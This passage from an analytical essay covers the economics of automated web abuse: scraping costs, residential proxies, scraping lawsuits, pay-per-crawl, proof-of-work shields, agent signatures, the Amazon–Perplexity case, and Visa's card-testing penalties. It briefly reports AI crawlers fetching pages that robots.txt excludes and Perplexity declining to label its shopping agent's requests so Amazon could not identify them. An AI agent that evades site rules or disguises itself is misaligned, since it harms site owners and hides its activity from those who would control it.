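A crawl can also cost the host more than the crawler. Cloud companies generally charge for data sent out but not for data received. The median page in one of Chan's test runs was 138 kilobytes, so a million pages of that size come to 138 gigabytes. At a hypothetical 5 cents per gigabyte, the hosts would pay $6.90, or about $1.40 if compression cut the data to a fifth, while Chan paid 46 cents per million pages.

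Scraping burdens small sites and libraries most because a crawler's load depends on how many pages a site has, while the site's budget tends to depend on how many readers it has. Suppose a library has two million catalogue pages and 500 readers a day who open ten pages each. One crawler that copies the catalogue every month makes about 67,000 requests a day, 13 times as many as the readers. A newspaper with as many pages and ten million page views a day would see its traffic rise by less than 1%. Catalogues also tend to build each page from a database on request, and a small library may have nobody on duty when the server slows down.

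Considerate crawling helps, but it conflicts with collecting everything. Chan waited at least 70 seconds between requests to the same site and crawled only about a million popular sites, partly to spare small ones. At that pace, copying the library's catalogue once would take more than four years. Some hosts now defend themselves by making each visitor's browser do a small calculation before it gets the page.

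### Household connections as an input

Sites often limit how many pages one internet address can request, and they treat data-centre addresses with more suspicion than home addresses. Scrapers therefore use paid residential proxies, which route their traffic through household internet connections. Proxy sellers usually charge by the gigabyte, and this spending is part of k, the cost of other inputs.

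Browser Use charges $5 per gigabyte for traffic through household connections and 20 cents per gigabyte for direct traffic. The table applies those prices to the median HTML page and to a fully loaded page, assumed to be 2 megabytes.

| Per 1,000 pages | Data | Direct | Household connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, HTML only | 0.138 GB | 3 cents | 69 cents |
| Full browser | 2 GB | 40 cents | $10 |

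For a script, the household traffic costs about 1,500 times as much as the computing, so the price per gigabyte determines which pages are worth copying and the price of automation hardly matters. Proxyway (2026), which reviews sellers of this traffic, reports that access costs up to 75% less than three years ago and that some grey-market sellers charge less than a dollar per gigabyte. At $1 per gigabyte, the script's thousand pages would cost 14 cents. Prices fell even as demand from AI companies helped the largest sellers grow by 50% or more a year, so supply must have grown faster than demand.

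Much of the supply comes from people who don't know they are providing it. Some households knowingly install the software to earn money from spare bandwidth, but more often it comes inside a cheap TV box or an app whose developer was paid to include it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cites research by the proxy-tracking company Spur that found such components in 42% of the apps available for LG's smart TVs and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. The owner pays for the electricity and the connection, and websites may block the household's IP address because of what strangers did through it.

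### What the takedowns removed

In May 2025 American authorities seized Anyproxy and 5socks, two services that sold access to hijacked home routers. Prosecutors said the operators had taken in more than $46 million. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reports that on 28 January 2026 Google announced it had taken legal action against IPIDEA, one of the world's largest residential proxy networks. Google obtained court orders against the web addresses that controlled the devices and set Android to protect its users automatically. Uren's *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (2026) cites a newspaper estimate that this would remove more than nine million Android devices from the network.

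Customers moved to a rival, NetNut, which the FBI and Google disrupted on 2 July. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least two million devices. The group had also seen IPIDEA recover part of its business by reselling capacity bought from competitors.

Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026) estimates the seizure's effect on the whole market. The company had seen 33 million internet addresses on NetNut in its last 30 days, far more than the number of devices because household addresses change often. It then looked for those addresses on other proxy networks. Based on the pattern in June, about 18 million would have reappeared within two weeks without the seizure, and 16.9 million did. The takedown therefore removed about 1.1 million addresses, or 3% of the original 33 million.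 Layer3 Intel collects its data by using these networks, and its article attacks both Google and a competing seller, but the comparison with June is a sensible way to separate the takedown's effect from ordinary turnover.

Overlap between sellers helps explain the small effect. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* reports that 46% of residential proxy addresses appear in more than one seller's pool. Closing one seller leaves the software on the television, where other sellers can keep using it. Action by app stores and TV makers would reduce the supply itself, so it has a better chance of raising the price.

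### What the courts have allowed

No general American law bans scraping, so site owners rely on laws about computer access, contracts and copyright. The best-known case involves hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In April 2022 a federal appeals court held that copying public pages probably doesn't break the federal anti-hacking law. But that November the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

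A website's terms of service bind only those who accept them. In January 2024 a California judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit a data company from copying public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out.

The anti-hacking law also requires a loss of at least $5,000 in most civil cases. In July 2024 a Delaware jury decided that Booking.com had broken it by getting another company to access part of Ryanair's website without permission. The judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved a large enough loss. A host that paid $6.90 per million pages would have to serve more than 700 million pages to lose $5,000 on bandwidth alone, although the cost of investigating and responding can also count.

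Whether a company may train AI on what it copies is a separate copyright question, and American trial judges differed on it in 2025. One rejected the defence of a company that had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters's text. Another allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought but not to keep a library of pirated copies, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. European Union law permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible pages unless the owner opts out in a machine-readable form, but its privacy rules still apply to public personal details.

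Site owners usually use a robots.txt file to list the pages crawlers should avoid, but compliance is mostly voluntary. TollBit found that 13.3% of AI bot visits in the second quarter of 2025 went against the file. PPC Land (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages the file ruled out. Some AI companies argue that a fetch at a user's request resembles the user's own visit, so rules for crawlers shouldn't apply. Publishers reply that the user reads the answer and never sees the page or its advertisements. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’* that more than 300 publishing executives planned to go to Washington in September to ask Congress for a law against scraping without permission.

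### Charging crawlers for pages

Site owners long tolerated search crawlers because search engines sent them readers. AI companies send far fewer. In July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers took 38,000 pages for each visitor the company sent back, down from 286,000 in January, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. Perplexity, an AI search company, took 194 pages per visitor. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* cites TollBit data for Europe in 2026 that show one human visitor for every 179 visits by AI bots.

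In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites and introduced an experimental alternative called pay-per-crawl. The site sets a price per request. A crawler that requests a page receives the web's long-unused "payment required" reply with the price attached, and gets the page only if it pays.

Charging per page can discourage wasteful crawling without ending useful crawling. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per page, a billion-page crawl would cost $1 million, compared with Chan's $462, so a company would choose its pages carefully. Copying the library's whole catalogue would cost $2,000 each time. Few companies would pay that every month, so the library would benefit mainly from fewer visits. An assistant that needs one page to answer a question could more easily afford the tenth of a cent.

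The price a site can charge for access depends on the cost of copying its pages without paying. With the figures above, that cost is about 70 cents per thousand pages for a script using household connections, plus the legal risk and the failed attempts. A large AI company has more to lose in court than an anonymous scraper, so it would probably pay more for permission. But as household connections get cheaper, the least scrupulous buyers will pay less.

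Google also limits the market. Its main crawler serves both search and AI, so a site that blocks it risks losing search visitors too. Google supplies about 88% of referral visits, by Cloudflare's count, so few publishers can risk blocking it, and Google has little reason to pay. Cloudflare, which competes with Google in some businesses, wants it to use separate crawlers for search and AI.

There is little public evidence of what tolls have earned. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, mostly negotiated one by one, and concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace publishers' lost income. They give no revenue figure for pay-per-crawl. A company promoting pay-per-crawl would probably have published a large figure if it had one. TollBit reported that the AI bot visits it redirected to its paywall rose by 360% between the first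 and second quarters of 2025, but those bots may have left without paying.

A related system, x402, uses the same "payment required" reply to let programs pay for data and services in digital currency. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) reports that only 474 (52%) of the 910 hosts advertising paid resources on x402's main payment network in June 2026 answered a check with a working request for payment. The check shows how many sellers were ready to be paid but does not show whether anyone was buying.

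## Defences that raise the cost of each attempt

A toll on crawlers charges them for every page they copy. Other defences also add a charge or reduce what an attempt earns, and each mainly changes one term of the profit formula, p × v − (c + k). Honest users bear part of the burden of every defence.

| Defence | Main term it changes | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Automation cost (c) | Everyone who has to solve one |
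| Proof of work | Automation cost (c) | People with slow computers |
| Phone or identity check | Other inputs (k) | People without accepted documents, or who want privacy |
| Deposit | Other inputs (k) | Customers with little money to spare |
| Background scores, blocking by card networks | Success rate (p) | Customers whom the system wrongly refuses |
| Delayed reward | Cash-out value (v) | Customers who have to wait |
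| Smaller offers, limits per person | Cash-out value (v) | Customers who would have used more |

In the earlier invented example, an attempt costs 7 cents, one in ten succeeds and a success is worth $2, so the abuser makes 13 cents per attempt. A defence can eliminate that profit by adding 13 cents to the cost, by cutting the success rate to 3.5%, or by cutting the value of a success to 70 cents.

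Charges per attempt work best where abusers fail much more often than customers do. An extra 13 cents per attempt adds $1.30 to an abuser's cost per success, because nine in ten of their attempts fail. An honest customer who succeeds the first time pays only 13 cents. If the charge is lost time rather than money, 13 cents is about half a minute for someone who earns $15 an hour.

### A puzzle for every email

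Proof of work makes a visitor's computer do a calculation that takes some time but that the site can check almost instantly. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it for email in 1992. In the best-known version, hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs the result through a function that scrambles it into a string of digits. It changes the number until the string starts with enough zeros. The recipient runs the function once to check. Including the address and time stops the sender from reusing an answer.

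Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to stop spam. A spammer's computer, with electricity and an internet connection, cost about $1 a day. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, it had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per email would limit it to that number.

If spam became scarcer, spammers could charge advertisers more. They had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and advertisers could afford that again if each sale earned them about $33, as sales of mortgage leads and fake medicines did. At that price, a spammer with 100 machines could earn $100 a day by sending 2,000 emails from each. Limiting a machine to 2,000 emails a day would require a puzzle that takes it 43 seconds to solve for each email.

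Spammers would buy fast machines while everyone else used what they had, and even the best puzzle design left a fourfold difference in speed. An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, apart from mailing lists. The difference in speed cuts the limit for people with slower machines from 33 times that average to 8 times.

Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who use other people's infected computers and pay nothing for the computing. If spammers controlled a million machines, bringing spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 emails a day. The puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes, and the margin would shrink to about 4.

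Records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider showed that 0.6% sent more than 8 times the average amount of email in a day, and 1.6% sent more than 4 times. Hourly limits would have affected 5% and 13% respectively, because many people switch on a computer and send their email in a burst, while a spammer's machines run all day. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email would not work unless what honest people and spammers could do differed by "many orders of magnitude". Exempting trusted senders would help, but they expected such schemes to be complicated and fragile.

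### The puzzle comes back for crawlers

Proof of work returned in 2025 as a defence against crawlers. Duke University Libraries began using a tool called Anubis that June, after finding that bots used up any server capacity the library added. Some visitors see a short message while their computer runs a small program. The library says bots usually can't run this program, while people with ordinary browsers pass automatically.

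The puzzle therefore works partly as a check that the visitor is running a real browser. By the earlier estimates, a script that only downloads pages costs 0.05 cents per thousand pages, and a browser costs 12.5 cents. At the same price for browser time, the two-second calculation costs less, at 0.005 cents, or 5 cents per thousand pages if every page had a puzzle. Either cost is large for a crawler but tiny for anyone seeking a $10 sign-up bonus. A browsing agent already runs a browser, so the puzzle would add only the two seconds, or about 0.25% to the cost of a 2-cent task.

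Reported results vary. In *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a forum discussion among open-access publishers, one participant reports that traffic fell by 60 to 70% and that nobody complained of being shut out. However, people the shield turned away may not have known where to complain. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* reports that the shield worked at Codeberg, a code-hosting community in Berlin, until crawlers began getting through and the site slowed down for its users.

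These defences can cause easily missed problems for honest users and for the sites that adopt them. In *Fighting bad bots*, a discussion on the forum of the Haiku operating system, the site's operator made the puzzle easier after people with weaker computers complained about the wait. According to the publishers' forum, some journals must report visitor numbers to funders, and those with a shield now report fewer visitors than those without one because they no longer count bots.

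### Making a success worth less

A customer who puts down a deposit gets it back if the account causes no trouble, so the charge depends on behaviour. Suppose a site holds $5 for a month, recognises nine abusive accounts in ten by then, and wrongly keeps the money of one honest customer in a hundred. An abuser loses an average of $4.50 per account. An honest customer loses an average of 5 cents, plus another 5 cents if going without the money costs 1% a month. The abuser therefore pays 45 times as much, far more than the factor of 4 to 8 that Laurie and Clayton found for puzzles. They thought one such scheme, the email company IronPort's "Bonded Sender", might help vouch for mailing lists.

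The 45-fold margin depends on the site judging honestly who has misbehaved. A site that keeps the deposits from accounts it closes earns money from each closure, so customers need a way to appeal. Even a fully refundable $5 deposit deters people who are only curious, who are often the people a free offer is meant for.

How well a delayed reward protects the merchant depends on how quickly the merchant detects abuse. Suppose a $10 reward is due after T days, and each day the merchant has a 5% chance of detecting an abusive account and cancelling the reward. The reward is then worth

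10 × 0.95^T

to the abuser, or $4.88 after two weeks and $2.15 after thirty days. Agents can keep waiting accounts looking active for a few cents a visit, but they do not shorten the wait. Honest customers get the full $10 later, and some lose interest in the meantime. Delay suits cashback and referral bonuses but not free trials.

A limit per verified person caps what an abuser can earn from one identity. Abuse stops paying when the total value of the claims allowed falls below the price of an identity. If another identity costs $5, a $10 welcome credit still attracts abuse, but a $4 credit does not. With phone verification at the American average of 26 cents, a limit of one claim per number would make abuse unprofitable only for offers worth less than that, so merchants need a stricter check or a smaller offer. Strict limits also block honest people, such as two housemates with the same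 address.

Lowering the cash-out value works without telling people from agents, because a $4 credit is worth $4 to whoever claims it. A background score has to judge each visitor, and it becomes less accurate as agents behave more like customers. Deposits and delays do require someone to spot abuse eventually, but they can go by what the account did over several weeks. An account that claimed a bonus and never bought anything looks the same whether a person or an agent opened it.

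### Honest customers send agents too

Shops now have the same problem with agents as card networks do, because blocking all automation also turns away genuine customers. The loss depends on how many of them then buy elsewhere.

Suppose a shop gets 1,000 automated checkouts, of which 950 come from honest customers' agents and bring in $8 of profit each, and 50 come from abusers and cost the shop $20 each. Blocking all automated checkouts would save $1,000 but put $7,600 of profit at risk. The shop would lose money overall if more than about 13% of the honest customers went elsewhere instead of buying in person.

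Shops and publishers face different choices about agents because a shop earns from a sale whether a person or an agent buys, while a publisher earns from advertisements that agents don't look at. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a new Cloudflare default, announced for 15 September, that blocks agents and training crawlers on pages with advertising at newly added sites unless the owner opts out. Because so much of the web relies on Cloudflare, this default will determine the initial treatment of agents at many sites.

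### Agents that sign their requests

A site can avoid blocking honest agents if it can recognise them, and Web Bot Auth is a method for doing so. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the published key. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, requires each signature to cover the address of the site or page and to include its start and expiry times. Someone who copied a signature could therefore not use it elsewhere or for long.

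Suppose that 90% of the honest agents visiting the invented shop sign and no abuser does. The shop can then admit 855 customers' agents immediately and refuse the rest. At worst it loses $760 in profit on 95 sales, and it still saves the $1,000. If only half of the honest agents sign, refusing the others puts $3,800 at risk, so the rule makes sense only when most honest agents sign.

Few AI agents signed their requests at first. Of the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Adoption has since grown. Google published instructions for checking its signatures on 4 May 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026), but it signs only some of its agent's requests, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. The standards body's working group formally adopted the method on 1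 September. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that Amazon's service for running agents signs by default and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many sites, check signatures. Lumar still calls the method niche on the open web.

A signature proves which company operates an agent, but not that the person who sent it is honest or that the site has agreed to the visit. Sites also cannot force visitors to sign, so Chowdhury's proposal, terms.txt, would reward agents that do. A site would publish its terms and prices for each kind of automated visitor, and only signed agents could read subscriber-only pages or buy access. An agent would carry a pass showing that it acts for a subscriber without revealing the subscriber's name. No other operator could use the pass, so it would be less worth stealing.

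Chowdhury measured the extra computing work at only 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request. The greater burden may fall on people who run their own agent on a home computer, because no well-known company signs for it. If sites admit only agents from a short list of companies, these people will have to switch to one of those agents or do the task by hand.

### Agents that pay

Card networks need the same information at the checkout. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes the company's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants verify a shopping agent's identity and intentions. Visa also reported that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% over six months, and 40% in the United States. Visa sells a remedy for this fraud, and the article doesn't say how many of the bots were AI agents.

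By October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). This shows that companies are connecting to the network, but it doesn't measure how much customers' agents buy through it.

Verifying the agent protects the merchant more than the customer. Visa's article also describes fake shops that use very low prices to trick shopping agents into handing over card details, and a genuine agent with a valid signature can still buy from one. The protocol is therefore most useful against card testing and other abuse aimed at real shops, where a network or merchant can be stricter with automated payments that lack a valid signature.

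### Amazon against Perplexity

Signing helps sites block agents as much as admit them, so an agent's operator may prefer not to be recognised. This was part of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

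Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking law and its Californian equivalent. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant off Amazon. The appeals court paused the order within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The law punishes someone who enters a computer without authorisation, and the judges took that to mean a person, not a software tool. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which returns instructions that the customer's computer carries out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges therefore found that the customer had entered Amazon's computers, with the assistant's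 help. They distinguished an earlier case that Facebook had brought against a company whose own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform.

The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

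The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the two anti-hacking laws. The ruling left open claims for breach of contract or of Amazon's terms of service. The result could be different for an agent that acts more independently, or whose maker's servers contact the shop directly. The ruling does not protect a customer who uses an agent to commit fraud.

The spread of signing depends more on the commercial side of the dispute than on the legal side. If a shop will use a signature only to refuse an agent, the agent's maker gains nothing by adding one. Signing should spread fastest among shops that give signed agents better service than unsigned ones.

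### Charging admission in model computation

Some services welcome agents but want to keep out scripts that submit junk by the thousand. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a reverse CAPTCHA for these services, a test that a language model can pass easily but a simple script cannot. The service fills a story template with random names and values, then asks a question about the story. The stories were 591 to 1,090 words long. The service knows the answer because it chose the values, and it needs about a third of a millisecond to produce a story and check the reply.

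Eight models answered 772 of 800 questions (96.5%) correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. Xu and Li suggest removing the questions that scripts can answer before using the rest. They also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour on a shopping site and classified an average of 95.8% of visits correctly, but the only people in that test were twelve volunteers from their own institute.

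A model used an average of 1,647 tokens to answer each question in the test. At a cheap model's price of 10 cents per million tokens, each answer would cost about a sixtieth of a cent. A thousand answers would cost around 16 cents, while CAPTCHA-solving services charge $1 to $4 per thousand. The test would therefore deter only junk submissions worth less than a sixtieth of a cent each. It would add less than 1% to an honest agent's cost for a 2-cent task.

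Xu and Li point out that the charge also depends on how often a service asks for it. If one answer admits a client for m submissions and costs f, then

Charge per submission = f / m

A test for every submission adds 16 cents per thousand submissions, while one test per 100 submissions adds only 0.16 cents per thousand. More frequent tests raise the cost for abusers and ordinary agents alike. Each test also took the models between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. The idea has not yet been tried against abusers with a reason to beat it, and Xu and Li say its value depends on whether the added cost changes the economics of large-scale abuse.

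### One proof per person

A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real person, distinct from every other holder. A government or other trusted issuer checks someone's identity once, and the holder can then prove to websites that a person is behind the visit without giving a name. Sites could use it to limit offers to one per person, which would make a second claim far more expensive than it is when a new phone number is enough. It would also suit customers who send agents, because it proves that a person is responsible for the visit even if software does the browsing.

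The main objection to such a proof is that it could let sites track people. *Clear Human Web* (2026) notes that when someone shows several websites their identity data from Europe's digital identity scheme, those sites can link the visits. A person's shopping, medical questions and political reading could then be traced to one identity, even if they now use a different name on each site. The European rules also require sites that want to check this data to register.

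In response, the paper proposes that the browser use a separate proof at each site, and only when the site asks. If each proof is unrelated to the others, two sites can't use them to match their records, but each can still tell when the same person returns. The paper would also require a proof from whoever publishes a site, so that readers know a person is responsible for the page.

Separate proofs do not resolve every objection. The issuer still decides who counts as a person, and anybody without accepted documents cannot use any site that requires the proof. Someone who keeps one account for work and another for a support group could no longer have both on a site that allows one per person. A wrongful ban would also last longer, since the person could not open a new account.

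## Who pays for cheap automated abuse

Small-scale abuse causes four kinds of loss: the money and goods that abusers take, what companies spend on defence, the fees and penalties that payment companies charge merchants, and the time and access that ordinary users lose, for example when a site wrongly bans them.

Of the losses from automated abuse, only the money abusers take depends on their success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site receives a million honest sign-ups a year and 10,000 abusive attempts. One attempt in ten succeeds and earns $2, so abusers take $2,000. The site pays $15,000 for software that screens visitors. Each honest visitor spends five seconds on a check, which comes to about $10,000 if an hour of their time is worth $7.20. If the software then improves and halves the success rate, abusers take $1,000, but the site's spending and the value of the visitors' lost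 time stay the same.

These figures don't prove that the site spends too much, because a good defence can keep losses small. Without any defence, the site might face 200,000 attempts and lose $40,000. Whether it spends too much depends on how much loss the last dollar of defence prevents.

The four parts also differ in who gains from them. The thief keeps a stolen $10 and a payment company collects an $8 penalty, but nobody gains the five lost seconds. The sum of all four is the burden on the people who bear the losses, which is larger than the loss to society as a whole.

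### Spam's hundred-to-one ratio

The best-known estimate of this imbalance comes from Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*. They estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the worldwide revenue of spammers and the shops they advertise, which was about $200 million.

The revenue estimate uses the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' networks. The cost estimate includes users' time and technology. Users lose time to spam that gets past filters and sometimes miss a real message that went to the junk folder. Companies pay for filtering and for servers with more than five times the capacity that email would otherwise need.

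The ratio is only approximate. The paper's abstract describes the $20 billion as an American cost, while a passage quoted by the British magazine New Statesman describes it as worldwide. If it is only American, the worldwide ratio is higher than 100. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts spammers' income at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67.

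The value of users' time is the most disputed part of the estimate. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign blog, objects to treating 22 seconds spent deleting spam as 15 cents of lost American output, or about $25 an hour, because people would not have worked during those seconds. That is a fair criticism of claims about lost output, but people also value their free time, so the right figure is probably between zero and $25 an hour. Even if the whole estimate were ten times too high, spam would still cost ten times what it earned.

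Digitopoly objects that the sum may be the cost of having open email. Open email is useful because it accepts messages from strangers, some of whom will be spammers. The same is true of a sign-up page. On this view, the cost is worth paying unless someone can find a cheaper way to stay open.

In an earlier draft, Reiley and Rao (2012) estimated that spam's ratio of cost to others to private gain was at least 100 times that of pollution from cars and three times that of car theft. The ratio is lower for car theft because the thief ends up with something of value, whereas a spammer bothers millions of people to make one sale.

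### Defence spending against criminal income

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) compared many kinds of crime after Britain's Ministry of Defence asked for a check on a widely doubted estimate that cybercrime cost £27 billion a year. It distinguished criminals' revenue, victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as sales lost because people fear fraud, and the cost of defence.

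| Kind of crime | Cost per citizen a year | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Much less than the amount stolen |
| Payment card fraud | A few tens of dollars | Roughly equal to the losses |
| New online frauds, such as fake antivirus software | Criminals earn a couple of dollars in total | With indirect costs, at least ten times what criminals earn |

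The pattern fits the invented site above. Tax fraud involves large sums and relatively few checks. A cheap online scam earns very little from each person it reaches, but everyone with a computer needs protection from it. The botnet behind a third of the spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion to prevent spam.

Card fraud also costs shops sales when they mistakenly refuse good customers. Merchants surveyed by Cybersource, a Visa company, rejected 4.3% of orders for fear of fraud. Cybersource sells fraud prevention, so Anderson and colleagues used a lower figure, assuming that a capable shop turns down valid orders worth 2% of its sales. They estimated the loss in Britain at $1.6 billion a year, more than seven times the $210 million lost to online card fraud. That probably overstates the loss to the country, since a customer refused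 by one shop can often buy from another, and a lost sale costs the shop its profit rather than the full price.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a follow-up by much the same team, reached similar conclusions. New computer crimes still cost each citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the systems that support both these crimes and payment fraud cost tens of dollars. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value, but payments had grown faster, so the share lost to fraud had fallen slightly. In the talk *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton (2019), one of the co-authors, summarised the findings as "defence costs outweigh actual losses".

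That summary no longer holds for cybercrime as a whole. Woods (2023), writing for a cyber insurer in *Research Redux*, points out that the 2019 study's ransomware data dated from 2017 at the latest, before losses reached billions of dollars. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate that cybercrime costs individuals about $200 billion a year and businesses another $200 billion in losses and recovery spending, compared with about $100 billion spent on defence. Their 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

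The two findings are compatible, because the newer estimate includes online fraud of every size, from coupon abuse to investment scams that can take a family's savings and ransomware attacks that can cost a company millions. It also leaves out indirect costs such as lost trust and lost sales. Coupon abuse and fake accounts resemble spam more than ransomware, so the costs of defence and inconvenience probably still exceed the money they take.

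National and global totals are too rough to show the effect of browsing agents. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime caused by AI would add about $100 billion a year. Even that would be hard to detect in the totals, and a doubling of coupon abuse would not show up at all.

### How the cost of card abuse reaches merchants

A stolen card can cost several businesses money. If a fraudster checks that a card works at one shop and sells its details, the buyer may then use it at a second shop. The issuer pays to replace the card, and the second shop usually bears the chargeback. The first shop loses no goods, but it may owe its payment company a fee for every attempted payment and another for every dispute.

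Visa can add a penalty through the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP), which took effect on 1 April 2025. It replaced five separate programs, and Visa presents it as a way to make acquirers improve their control of risk. Visa (2025) defines the main measure, which covers only payments made without the card present, as

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

Each term is a monthly count of cases, so a $1 test payment counts as much as a $1,000 theft. If the issuer reports a payment as fraud and the cardholder also disputes it, the payment counts twice. Disputes that the merchant settles early through approved services generally don't count. A merchant near the limit therefore has a reason to refund a doubtful claim instead of contesting it, which helps customers who dispute purchases they really made.

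On 1 April 2026, Visa lowered the ratio at which it classes a merchant as "excessive" from 2.2% to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region. The ratio is the number of fraud reports and disputes divided by the number of settled payments, and the merchant must also have at least 1,500 of these cases in the month. The change made no difference to merchants with fewer than about 68,000 settled payments a month, because 1,500 cases already exceeded 2.2% of their payments. A merchant with 200,000 payments could previously have up to 4,399 cases without being classed as excessive, and can now have only 2,999.

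The fees appear in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a guide by the payment company Checkout.com:

| Who is over the limit | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|
| Acquirer, at 0.5% to 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer, at 0.7% or more, for its merchants at 0.5% or more | $8 |
| Merchant, at 1.5% or more | $8 |
| Merchant, over the enumeration limit | $8 |

A merchant with a ratio of 0.5%, a third of its own limit, can therefore trigger fees because its acquirer's other customers have too much fraud. Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the fees on to the merchants that contributed to the problem, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

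A separate test for enumeration counts attempts, including those that banks decline. A merchant fails if Visa identifies at least 300,000 enumeration attempts in a month and they make up at least 20% of the merchant's payment requests. An ordinary shop under attack could meet both conditions without selling anything to the attacker.

Visa does not normally charge for a first breach. Solidgate's *Visa*, a guide from another payment company, describes a 90-day grace period for merchants that have stayed out of the program for a year. During that time, a merchant must still explain the problem and submit a plan every month. A merchant that keeps failing to comply can lose its merchant account, which may be worse for an online shop than any fee.

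### One shop and 400,000 attempts

Suppose a small online shop takes 3,000 payments a month, makes a profit of $4 on each, and normally has 10 fraud reports and disputes. In one month, card testers attempt 400,000 payments of $1 each, and banks approve 2,000 of them. The shop ships nothing. It refunds 1,200 of the approved payments, and cardholders dispute the other 800. Issuers report 1,000 payments as fraud.

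All the fees in this example except Visa's $8 are invented. The payment company charges 2 cents per attempt, 30 cents per approved payment and $15 per dispute.

| Item | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|
| 400,000 attempts at 2 cents | $8,000 |
| 2,000 approved payments at 30 cents | $600 |
| 800 disputes at $15 | $12,000 |
| Total before Visa's penalty | $20,600 |
| 1,810 cases at $8, if the grace period has ended | $14,480 |
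| Total with Visa's penalty | $35,080 |

The shop normally makes a profit of $12,000 a month, so even the smaller bill uses up more than seven weeks' profit. The testers took no goods, and the shop returned every dollar it received from them. Its VAMP ratio is 1,810 cases divided by 5,000 settled payments, or 36%, and the shop also fails the enumeration test.

Most small shops would avoid Visa's penalty because of its minimums, but they would still pay for the attack. With a quarter as many attempts and cases, this shop would fall below both minimums and still owe its payment company $5,150.

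The bill also depends on how quickly someone responds. If the payment company blocked the attack after 20,000 attempts, the shop would owe about $1,030. The payment company can see the surge in attempts as it happens, while the shop's owner may be asleep. But in this example the company earns 2 cents from each attempt it lets through, so it has less reason to act quickly.

### Time, access and worse offers

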